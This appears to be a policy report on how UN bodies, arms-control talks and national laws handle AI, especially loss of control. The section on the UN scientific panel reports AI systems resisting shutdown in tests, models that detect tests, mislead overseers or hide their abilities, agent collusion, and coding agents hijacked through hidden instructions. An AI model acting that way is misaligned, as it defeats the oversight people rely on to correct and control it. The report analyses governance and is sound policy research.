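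Delegates gave similar accounts in July. Georgia's delegate said that terrorist groups use AI for propaganda, recruitment and fundraising, and Malaysia's added that they use it to plan attacks. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, described groups that use algorithms to spread tailored propaganda and then move the people it reaches into private, encrypted channels.

These statements agree, but they are general. The officials gave no numbers and described no particular attack in which AI made the difference, and governments that want more powers have an interest in stressing the threat. The evidence on drones is more concrete. Morocco's delegate told the Assembly that armed groups and other non-state actors had used military-grade drones in at least nine African countries. This difference in evidence may partly explain why the UN has separate principles for drones but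 not for AI.

The Secretary-General also published a 21-page report in February, *Activities of the United Nations System* (2026), on what the UN system had done to carry out the strategy between 2023 and 2025. The Assembly had requested the report in the 2023 resolution to prepare for the review. Malaysia's delegate cited the Secretary-General's concern about the misuse of emerging technologies and noted that the threat often changes faster than the rules against it.

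UN staff were already working on AI specifically before the review. The Office of Counter-Terrorism and South Korea's UN mission scheduled an event for February 12, 2026 to launch the first UN practice guide on AI and the prevention of violent extremism, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance takes focus at UN security dialogue*. The guide gives advice based on human rights for using AI against extremism, for example to detect it early, and covers the ethical and operational risks. Officials linked the event to deepfakes and algorithms that amplify extremist content.

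The UN produced a guide on AI alone while its main counter-terrorism text was stalled, which weakens the claim that the common framework delayed everything. The narrower focus on AI again left the purpose unchanged, since the guide deals with AI as a tool, this time for people who work against terrorism.

### Is misuse the right subject for these bodies?

There is a good case that the UN's counter-terrorism bodies should concentrate on terrorists. Their staff know about financing, border checks, recruitment and criminal investigation, and they advise interior ministries and police forces. This would not help much if a company could no longer shut down one of its models, because the counter-terrorism bodies lack the understanding of the model and the authority over the company that a response would need.

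The shared list also suits how terrorists work. A group might write its propaganda with AI, raise money in cryptocurrency and attack with a drone, and an investigator who follows the group will meet all three. If each technology had its own resolution, the same police officers would have three texts to read. Malaysia's delegate raised these three technologies together and asked for a coordinated response.

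Some member states would also resist a wider mandate. Saudi Arabia's delegate, speaking for the Islamic bloc, warned against extending the strategy beyond its core purpose to subjects that other forums could handle better. The warning would apply to loss of control over AI, although it wasn't about AI.

Misuse and loss of control overlap in one case, where a terrorist group obtains a capable model, removes its safeguards, sets it to work on an attack and then cannot stop it. The Assembly's paragraph would cover the group's use of the model. It is less clear that the paragraph would help, because the most useful step would be to stop the group from acquiring the model, and negotiators dropped the word "acquisition" in 2023.

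The omission of loss of control in general is little reason to criticize the UN's counter-terrorism policy. It would matter if governments pointed to the 2023 paragraph as proof that the UN had dealt with the dangers of AI, but the delegates who praised the paragraph in July did so because it addressed terrorists' misuse of technology. Those who want the UN to act on loss of control also have a practical reason to look elsewhere, because a paragraph about it in the 2026 review would have failed along with every other new proposal.

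## What have UN talks on autonomous weapons as "emerging technologies" produced?

The UN's arms control talks also deal with AI under the label "emerging technologies", but their subject is weapon autonomy. Since 2014, governments have discussed weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. They have agreed on a description of such weapons and a set of possible rules, but have not started to negotiate a treaty.

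### The convention and its mandates

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that strike soldiers and civilians alike. The convention contains general provisions, and five protocols set the rules on particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties can therefore add a protocol on a new weapon without reopening the others. However, they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

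In 2013 the parties agreed to discuss "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", and informal expert meetings began the next year. In 2016 the parties replaced these meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), open to all parties, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties have since changed the group's task several times.

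| Year of decision | Task |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss the subject informally |
| 2016 | Continue the discussion in a formal expert group |
| 2021 | "Elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

In diplomacy, an "instrument" is any agreed text, binding or not. In 2023 the parties added the phrase "without prejudging its nature", which let the experts draft rules before anyone had decided whether the rules would be binding.

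### The agreement of September 2026

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, and it met formally for only 30 days in that time. In 2024 he gave the delegates a draft, known as the rolling text, which they revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

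The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, but only after large cuts. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarises a Washington Post investigation for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats pushed the group to delete several safeguards:

- a requirement that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way;
- a requirement to take ethics into account;
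- human review, before an attack, of the targets that an AI system has picked.

This happened in a closed meeting, without UN cameras or civil society observers. The United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Before the session, Belgium's delegate had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

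Austria's delegate confirmed part of this account at a preparatory meeting the following week. In an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the delegate complains about "important paragraphs deleted" and late changes by "a few delegations". Austria still wanted to negotiate from the remaining text, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also called the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

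### What the draft elements require

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, is the experts' draft from before the final cuts. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the target's parameters in advance, or if it is used only to destroy objects.

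The experts wrote that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use of such weapons lawful. States should ensure it through five measures:

1. A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses what the law requires.
2. The people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
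3. The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including by learning as it operates.
4. People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it has a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.
5. The weapon stays within a defined perimeter, and its users restrict it to military objects.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to find and attack radar vehicles in a certain valley for two hours. The drone is an autonomous weapon under this description, even though the commander chose the type of target. If its software has learned that fuel trucks often travel with radar vehicles, it must not start attacking the trucks for that reason. Someone must be able to call it off, or it must disable itself.

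"Context-appropriate" gives states a lot of discretion, since a ship's defence against missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town. The five measures are also only recommendations, worded as what states "should" do. The firmer provisions mostly restate international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon.

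The adopted report has the same main parts, including a requirement of human judgement and control, but governments don't think it commits them to much. On the last day of the September session, Turkey's delegate said that the wording set no new legal standard and did not require constant human control, according to another United Nations transcript.

### Would the elements cover a general-purpose AI agent?

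The third and fourth measures are close to the narrow definition of keeping control over AI. A weapon that rewrote its own mission and could not be switched off would fail both. The draft also covers testing weapons in realistic conditions and investigating incidents that may have broken the law. Diplomats working under the label "emerging technologies" thus drafted specific measures for machines that stop following their instructions.

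But the measures apply only to weapons, so none of the draft elements would have applied to the coding agent that caused the outage at Amazon's cloud business. The duties also fall on states and their armed forces, which must take the rules into account when they design, develop and use a weapon. A company that trains a general-purpose model has no duty of its own under the draft.

Military uses of general-purpose AI are harder to classify. If an army builds such a model into an armed drone, the whole system is a weapon, and the measures apply to the model's behaviour as part of it. If the model only proposes targets and an officer approves each one, the system falls outside the description because a human has intervened. The deleted requirement for human review mattered here because an officer who approves a machine's suggestions without checking them has little control.

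An AI agent that a military uses to break into enemy computers is even harder to classify. The experts did not say that a weapon must be a physical object, but they were working under a convention on conventional weapons. They also left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later.

The draft therefore covers agent autonomy only where it is part of weapon autonomy. This limit comes from the subject governments chose in 2013, so a treaty on autonomous weapons that did not mention emerging technologies would have had it too.

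### The review conference of November 2026

The parties had to decide on the next step at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from November 16 to 20. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower plan by Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

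According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the plan for 2028 had clear majority support early in the week but then lost its main parts one by one. Russia blocked the conference's agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative wording in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday night, those who wanted a treaty gave up the word "protocol", and at about two in the morning they accepted a mandate to "negotiate" an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both terms had been removed by half past three.

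The UN arms conference did not start treaty negotiations. The expert group will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons.

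Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". This is partly fair, because the compromise applies the verb "elaborate" to an instrument, whereas in 2021 the parties had applied it to "possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Still, the change is small for five years' work, and either of the two opponents can block a binding text again in 2028. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, had urged states to agree on binding rules. It regretted that they had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).

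### Why have the talks been so slow?

Negotiations on a binding instrument would probably have begun by now if the talks used majority voting instead of consensus. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such an instrument or were open to negotiating one, and 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on October 29.

The rule matters because powerful countries want to use it. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that autonomous weapons have "big advantages" and can make attacks less harmful, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. In the United States, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. According to Tan, several provisions in that directive resembled those that American diplomats helped to delete from the UN text. The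 government may not have wanted to accept such provisions in the UN text when it was about to reconsider its own.

There is also a serious argument for requiring consensus. A treaty that the United States and Russia refuse to join would not bind them, and they are among the countries whose weapons matter most. Britain's delegate called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject, and in den Bosch argued that it brings together states with very different views on security. Countries that want a ban could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would give them clear rules, but some of the most important countries would not join.

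Lack of time also contributed, though more days would hardly have changed Russia's position. The talks get about ten days a year, which is not much for a text that lawyers from 128 countries can dispute line by line. In 2025 the parties' annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, with no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

Grouping AI with other technologies explains very little by comparison. The mandate has a broad label but covers only autonomous weapons, so the experts did not have to settle a dispute about biotechnology or quantum computing before writing about them. In the UN's counter-terrorism review, by contrast, disputes over gender and religion delayed wording on AI.

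The convention's record with other weapons also suggests that the label was not decisive, because the outcomes fit military interests better than the age of the technology. The parties banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, when the weapons were new and few armies were keen to keep them, but failed in 2011 to agree on a protocol about cluster munitions, which armies had used for decades.

### Did the word "emerging" help states wait?

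Azad thinks the word "emerging" has done the most harm in these talks. In a statement in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Dutch chair similarly said that what delegates had begun discussing as "a concern of the future" had become "a topic of today". The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that countries are already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention.

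The label "emerging technologies" may have delayed the talks in two ways. A mandate to discuss "emerging technologies in the area of" certain weapons lets delegates talk about technology for years without deciding which weapons they mean. The label also suggests that the weapons don't quite exist yet, so a government can call any restriction premature. Russia's delegate came close to making that argument in September 2026, when he said he saw no convincing case for "preventive" restrictions, although armies were already using such weapons.

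Supporters of a treaty, however, have used the same idea to argue for speed. Austria's delegate said that rapid technological advances left "no more time to dwell", and China's delegate supported developing rules for emerging technologies under the convention. The word "emerging" probably made it easier to put off a definition in the early years, when few governments had a firm position. It is a weaker explanation for what happened in 2026, when the experts had a description and a draft. By then, Russia's main argument was that the law of armed conflict already applies to every weapon, which doesn't depend on the weapon being new.

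## What changed when the UN gave AI its own bodies?

In the UN's talks on terrorism and weapons, governments treat AI as something people use to attack others. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for AI alone, a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly excluded military AI from both, so an AI agent that an army uses to break into computers is outside their mandate. It isn't clear that the weapons talks cover such an agent either.

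### What each body may do

An advisory group that the UN Secretary-General had set up in October 2023 proposed both bodies, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). Governments accepted the proposal in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, a framework for digital technology in general. The UN General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

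| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society |
| Task | Review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss international cooperation and share experience |
| Product | One report a year, plus short briefs on single topics | A summary by two co-chairs |
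| Power over governments or developers | None | None |

The Secretary-General proposes the panel's members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but not recommend a law against it. The panel has no right to inspect a model or demand data from a developer.

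The Assembly gave the dialogue seven subjects:

1. safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
2. gaps in countries' capacity to use and develop AI;
3. social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects;
4. compatibility between different countries' rules;
5. human rights;
6. transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight";
7. open-source software, open data and open models.

Governments could discuss loss of control under the first or the sixth subject, but the Assembly did not name it.

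### Which governments supported them?

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on August 26, 2025. This shows only that no government objected strongly enough to ask for one, though *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents it as a sign of broad support. Some governments were clearly keener than others. Germany, Japan and Spain gave money to the panel, as did the Omidyar Network, a private foundation. The Assembly had provided no new budget and relied on such donations.

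According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the United States took part in the first dialogue only at working level, and its speaker, a White House science adviser, stressed AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. The European Commission's representative wanted a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

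The United States and China were also building their own groups. In June 2026 the State Department held the second summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, which then had 24 signatories. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so the UN bodies can do little about frontier AI if either government prefers to work outside the UN.

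### What the panel wrote about loss of control

The panel published its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on July 1. Its members had been in office since February and wrote the text in about a month and a half.

They rejected the idea that AI is one emerging technology among many, writing that it is "not simply another emerging technology". They gave four reasons:

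- People have adopted AI unusually fast.
- A few companies and countries control the computing power needed for the strongest systems.
- AI affects intellectual work, whereas earlier automation mostly changed physical labour.
- Language models produce fluent text more easily than accurate text.

Loss of control is not one of the panel's four reasons. The first reason also rests on an uneven comparison between the two months ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users and the 15 years the World Wide Web took to reach a billion. The panel later comes closer to the argument for separate treatment when it writes that AI agents "mark a qualitative break" and that mistakes are not always reversible.

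The panel writes that people lack reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous AI systems, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. It adds that evidence of agents violating instructions is accumulating, and that in laboratory tests AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

Engineers can rarely guarantee that complex software will behave as intended, so the lack of a guarantee does not by itself make a disaster likely. Tests give good reason for confidence in ordinary software, but less with AI. The panel explains that some models can detect tests, and some mislead people about what they know or can do. For example, a model that recognises a test might obey an order to shut down, then resist the same order when it is doing real work. Developers also design most of the safety tests, and government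 experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share.

The panel's wording on shutdown is stronger than the evidence it presents. The panel does not describe any of the experiments, and its only citation for models that lie and cheat to avoid shutdown is a 2024 survey of research on AI deception. Readers can't tell which systems resisted, how often, or how closely the tests resembled normal use. The UK AI Security Institute's report on unsanctioned action by agents, from the same month, was more specific. The panel also never defines "loss of control", although its examples fit the narrow sense of the term.

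The panel treats agent autonomy as the main reason the risk is growing. It calls AI agents a "governance step change" and gives several reasons:

- Current oversight doesn't reliably catch a model that hides its abilities or pretends to share its developers' aims.
- Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 percent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and people may find it harder to control systems that outsmart them.
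- Tests of a single agent can't reveal dangers that arise when several agents interact, such as collusion.
- Attackers can hijack agents. By hiding instructions in the material that widely used coding agents read, they got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts.
- Nobody has turned "human oversight" into a requirement that an inspector could measure.

According to the panel, placing a human reviewer at every step, or at the end, does not automatically improve the outcome. It suggests assigning people to tasks where uncertainty is high, context matters, ethical judgement is necessary or no automatic check exists. The panel may not make recommendations, but it comes close to one when it writes that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting "need to account for" who has operational control of an agent.

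### How much of the report concerns loss of control?

The two sections of the report that deal most with loss of control cover the difficulty of measuring AI and the rise of agents. They fill about three of the main text's 36 pages, and part of that space goes to benchmarks, cybersecurity and faster scientific research. The sections on security and governance add a few sentences on control, but no section has it as its title. The sections on human rights, disinformation, culture and children take up about nine pages. The rest covers jobs and productivity, health, schools, farming, the environment, and the gap between rich and poor countries.

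The panel gave loss of control more prominence than the page count suggests. Its executive summary has a paragraph on the risk. At the launch, co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, summarized the findings in three headlines, the third of which was "control is not guaranteed", according to an automatic UN transcript. The other co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said in a UN press release (United Nations, 2026) that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm from AI "either on its own or due to malicious users". Bengio thus put loss of control next to misuse, which governments in the counter-terrorism talks did not do.

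The panel's plans suggest that loss of control could easily become a lower priority. The panel has proposed briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work, and possibly on space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. It can add others, but it has not announced one on loss of control. It lists the labour market and biological weapons among the areas where the evidence is too weak for firm conclusions, but not loss of control, although it calls keeping AI agents controllable an unsolved problem.

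Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from very different backgrounds had to agree on it. Their agreement makes its warnings on control harder to dismiss as the view of a few alarmed specialists. She described the findings as the minimum on which all the members agreed, but according to its disclaimer, the report reflects only a broad consensus and no member has to endorse every point.

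### An earlier assessment outside the UN

Another international group of scientists had assessed these risks five months before the UN panel did. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI with more than 100 experts. It belongs to a series requested by the governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts decided on the content.

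Experts wrote both reports, which focus on general-purpose AI and have no legal force. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants at a July meeting of AI policy specialists noted that both reports find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system.

The agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bengio chaired one group and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the earlier report repeatedly. One borrowed idea is the "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may have it only when it is too late. The UN panel contributed a wider audience more than new findings. Its members come from 37 countries and report to all 193 UN member states, many of which had no adviser on the earlier report. That audience probably also explains the panel's wider range of subjects, since a government with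 few computers and no AI developer has other priorities.

### The Geneva dialogue

At the launch, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's job. Ressa added that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva".

The first Global Dialogue took place there on July 6 and 7. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the official attendance as more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. Companies, academics and campaign groups attended alongside the governments.

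The four themes on the agenda were AI's opportunities and effects, the divide between countries, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and human rights and oversight. Loss of control was not a separate theme, but governments heard about the risk through the panel, which had an hour to present its report, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The organisers of the session on safe AI combined safety with the compatibility of national rules, and the opening speakers spent much of their time on compatibility. The first facilitator compares national AI rules to electrical plugs, which differ between countries but work with an adapter, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*.

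Two opening speakers came closer to the question of control. The session's Costa Rican co-chair wanted countries to be able to verify an AI agent's identity, trace who had given it a task, audit its actions and revoke its permissions. These measures would help people stop a misbehaving agent, although she proposed them so that agents could operate safely across borders. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, called for precautionary action on "the most severe risks".

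The dialogue ended without a decision or a joint commitment. The co-chairs wrote a summary, and UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

1. AI has great promise for development, provided governments weigh the risks and build countries' capacity to use it.
2. Divides in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them requires investment and cooperation.
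3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to work together.

Three of these four points of agreement match themes on the agenda. The remaining theme, safety, did not become a separate point of agreement, and none of the four points mentions loss of control.

Governments' priorities help explain this. Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. By "safety", though, campaigners may have meant protection from deliberate misuse rather than from loss of control. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a request for bans mostly on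 deliberate uses of AI: mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that makes weapons of mass destruction more dangerous.

Some specialists considered another route, a possible global compact on extreme AI risks. The Red Cross committee and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy hosted their discussion, according to FES Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A study presented there compared the efforts of the EU and seven countries, including the United States and China, and found common ground on testing models before release, protecting their weights and reporting incidents. These measures address the problem much more directly than the dialogue's four points, but the experts' discussion bound no government.

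### Did a separate body make the difference?

On the day the panel published its report, the General Assembly voted to keep its 2023 counter-terrorism text. Both documents came from the UN under the same political conditions, but only the panel's report, which covered AI alone, mentioned loss of control. This looks like good evidence that covering AI in a common framework with other emerging technologies had a drawback.

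But governments negotiated the counter-terrorism text, whereas the panel's members served in a personal capacity and needed no government's approval for their wording. The Geneva dialogue helps separate the effect of this independence from that of a separate mandate, because it dealt only with AI but governments had a leading part in it. Its points of agreement left out loss of control, even though the panel had just presented that risk to the same audience. Scientific independence therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the separate mandate.

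The mandate still helped, because a panel on all emerging technologies would have had fewer AI specialists and less space to cover shutdown, deception and agents. A yearly report is also easier to update than a resolution that governments have to renegotiate. But loss of control was never a likely subject for a counter-terrorism text, so its absence there is weak evidence of what governments would have written in a resolution on AI risks.

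### The 2027 session

The second dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and the panel plans to publish its first full report that year. The co-chairs, whose task at the first dialogue was to write a summary, are now to hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Governments could make loss of control one of those areas, singling it out for the first time in the dialogue, but any agreement would still not bind developers.

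The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide then whether the panel and the dialogue continue. The resolution provides for a dialogue every year but sets the arrangements only for 2026 and 2027, and some participants at the July policy meeting understood it to guarantee just one more session. Because the review will be a negotiation about digital technology as a whole, a dispute over another subject could delay the renewal of both AI bodies.

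## Do laws written for AI cover loss of control?

The UN's AI bodies can describe the danger of losing control of AI, but unlike legislatures, they can't require developers to address it. Although several legislatures have passed laws specifically about AI, few of the rules governments have written for AI concern loss of control, and even fewer bind the companies that train the models. The main exceptions in force are the EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53).

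### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that they call AI middle powers. They chose places where no local company had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations by July 30, 2026. France and Canada were borderline cases because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there. The sample also includes the EU as a whole, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

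The researchers read laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft bills, and sorted the relevant provisions into four areas:

1. **Systemic risk assessment.** Someone has to look for risks that could seriously harm a whole sector or society.
2. **Evaluation and verification.** Someone has to test what a model does, or check what its developer claims about it.
3. **Prohibitions and monitoring.** The rule forbids a use, a capability or a result, or makes someone watch for breaches.
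4. **Serious incident reporting.** Someone has to notify an authority after serious harm.

They also recorded where a government had no rule. They called an absence confirmed only if they had searched every type of official source for that jurisdiction and an outside expert had reviewed the results and pointed out nothing they had missed. If they couldn't finish the search, they marked the area "coverage uncertain". South Africa had confirmed absences in all four areas because the government had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April 2026. A more thorough search could still overturn a confirmed absence.

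The survey found 382 provisions in 101 documents and confirmed that provisions were absent in 205 other cases. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and more than half of those are from the EU and Brazil. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid a harmful result. An inspector can test for a forbidden capability before a company releases a model, but can catch a forbidden use only after it happens. But only about a fifth of the capability bans are binding, compared with about half of the use bans.

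The 382 provisions involve 144 public bodies, and nearly four in five of these existed before they worked on AI. Governments created the other 31 for AI, but only four of the 31 can enforce anything, and one of those four exists only in a Kenyan bill.

### How many provisions concern loss of control?

Schwab and colleagues made a special effort to find rules on loss of control. They normally counted a document only if it defined general-purpose AI or dealt with risks specific to it, but a provision on loss of control was enough by itself, because they thought that narrow AI systems don't carry this risk. Their definition of loss of control covers the strict sense of the term as well as systems that resist oversight or repeatedly improve themselves.

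Even so, they found only 11 provisions on risk assessment that mention loss of control, compared with 21 that mention fundamental rights and 21 that mention cyber risks. Five of the 11 require an assessment before release, all of them in EU documents. Another four leave the assessment to a public authority.

Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, four call for testing whether people can stop or override a system. Three are in one framework from the Australian state of New South Wales, and the fourth is in Indian guidelines. Nearly three quarters of the prohibitions on loss of control come from the United Arab Emirates. These counts can't be added together because one provision can belong to several areas.

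Four governments worded their rules on loss of control very differently.

| Government | What the rule covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | AI that hurts or deceives people autonomously | Ethical advice |
| New South Wales | Limits on self-replication, and a switch that stops the system at once | Mandatory for state agencies |
| India | Human approval of critical actions that an AI system takes by itself | Guidelines |
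| European Union | A developer's duty not to go ahead | Commitment by companies that sign the code of practice |

The New South Wales framework has the most detailed questions. Officials must ask whether they can shut a system down without resistance, and whether it shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation. But this duty applies to the agency that wants to use the system. If the agency finds that a chatbot resists shutdown, it can refuse to use it, but the developer can still sell it to others.

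South Korea's AI law of 2025, by contrast, requires developers to assess and manage the risks of their models, but it doesn't name loss of control or any other catastrophic risk. The strictest duties apply to a model only if its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it is among the most advanced, and it could have a severe impact. The Korean law is probably more useful against loss of control than the Emirati advice, even though only the advice mentions the danger. A Korean regulator could ask a developer about shutdown as part of a general risk assessment, whereas nobody has to follow the Emirati principles.

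The only binding international treaty on AI imposes no duty specific to loss of control. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024 as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Schwab and colleagues left it out of their count because its rules address AI systems in general and mention neither loss of control nor AI's potential to help people make weapons of mass destruction.

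However, laws about AI applied to developers more often than other rules did. About a quarter of the documents in the survey govern a single sector, such as finance or elections, and add provisions on AI. Only four of the provisions in these documents call for an evaluation of the model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. The only binding, economy-wide duties on developers to assess or test general-purpose models come from the EU's and South Korea's AI laws. In this sample, governments bound developers only through laws written for AI, and most governments that wrote about AI imposed no binding duties on developers.

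### What the survey cannot show

The survey leaves out the United States and China, where companies build nearly all frontier models. A government in Peru or Kenya can't license or tax a developer in California, so regulating the local banks, ministries and platforms that use the developer's model makes sense. The shortage of duties on developers may be due as much to where developers are based as to neglect.

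The researchers also excluded defence and national security, and most technology-neutral law. The survey therefore can't show whether product liability or computer crime law already covers an AI agent that people can no longer control, or whether governments would have done better or worse with a common framework.

Incident reporting laws may also leave out near misses. Schwab and colleagues counted a reporting duty only if it began after serious harm. They write that no government in the sample has a binding duty to report near misses, but concede that their method could have missed one. For loss of control, near misses are the reports a government would most want, since it may not be able to recover once control is lost.

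The figures on binding law may also make some governments look weaker than they are. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", although it creates no legal duty. The survey also slightly favors the EU, because the researchers based their four areas and their definition of general-purpose AI partly on EU law.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The EU presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though the developer can contest this. A model trained with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is above this threshold but below the Korean and Californian ones.

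The company that provides such a model must:

- test it, including with adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- protect the model against theft and tampering;
- report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay".

The Code of Practice of 2025 lists the systemic risks a company should consider. One is loss of control, which under the code means that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if nobody has been hurt and the loss isn't permanent. A developer who follows the code therefore has to consider the danger well before a disaster.

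However, the code binds only the companies that sign it, and signing doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act. In 2026 the EU gave up the power to make such codes generally valid, and it has not yet adopted a technical standard that could replace the code. A developer that hasn't signed still has to assess systemic risk, but it has more room to argue about which risks that includes.

The Act is stronger on enforcement. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could start fining their developers a year later. The AI Office can demand information and evaluate models itself. Eleven jurisdictions in the survey have a body that evaluates AI, but Schwab and colleagues found that only the AI Office can act on its results. Britain's AI Security Institute tests only the models that companies choose to submit and can't order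 changes to them.

The AI Office has also contracted METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, to support the Office's methods for assessing the risk of loss of control. But the Act doesn't require companies to let independent experts test their models, so a lot still depends on companies' own test results.

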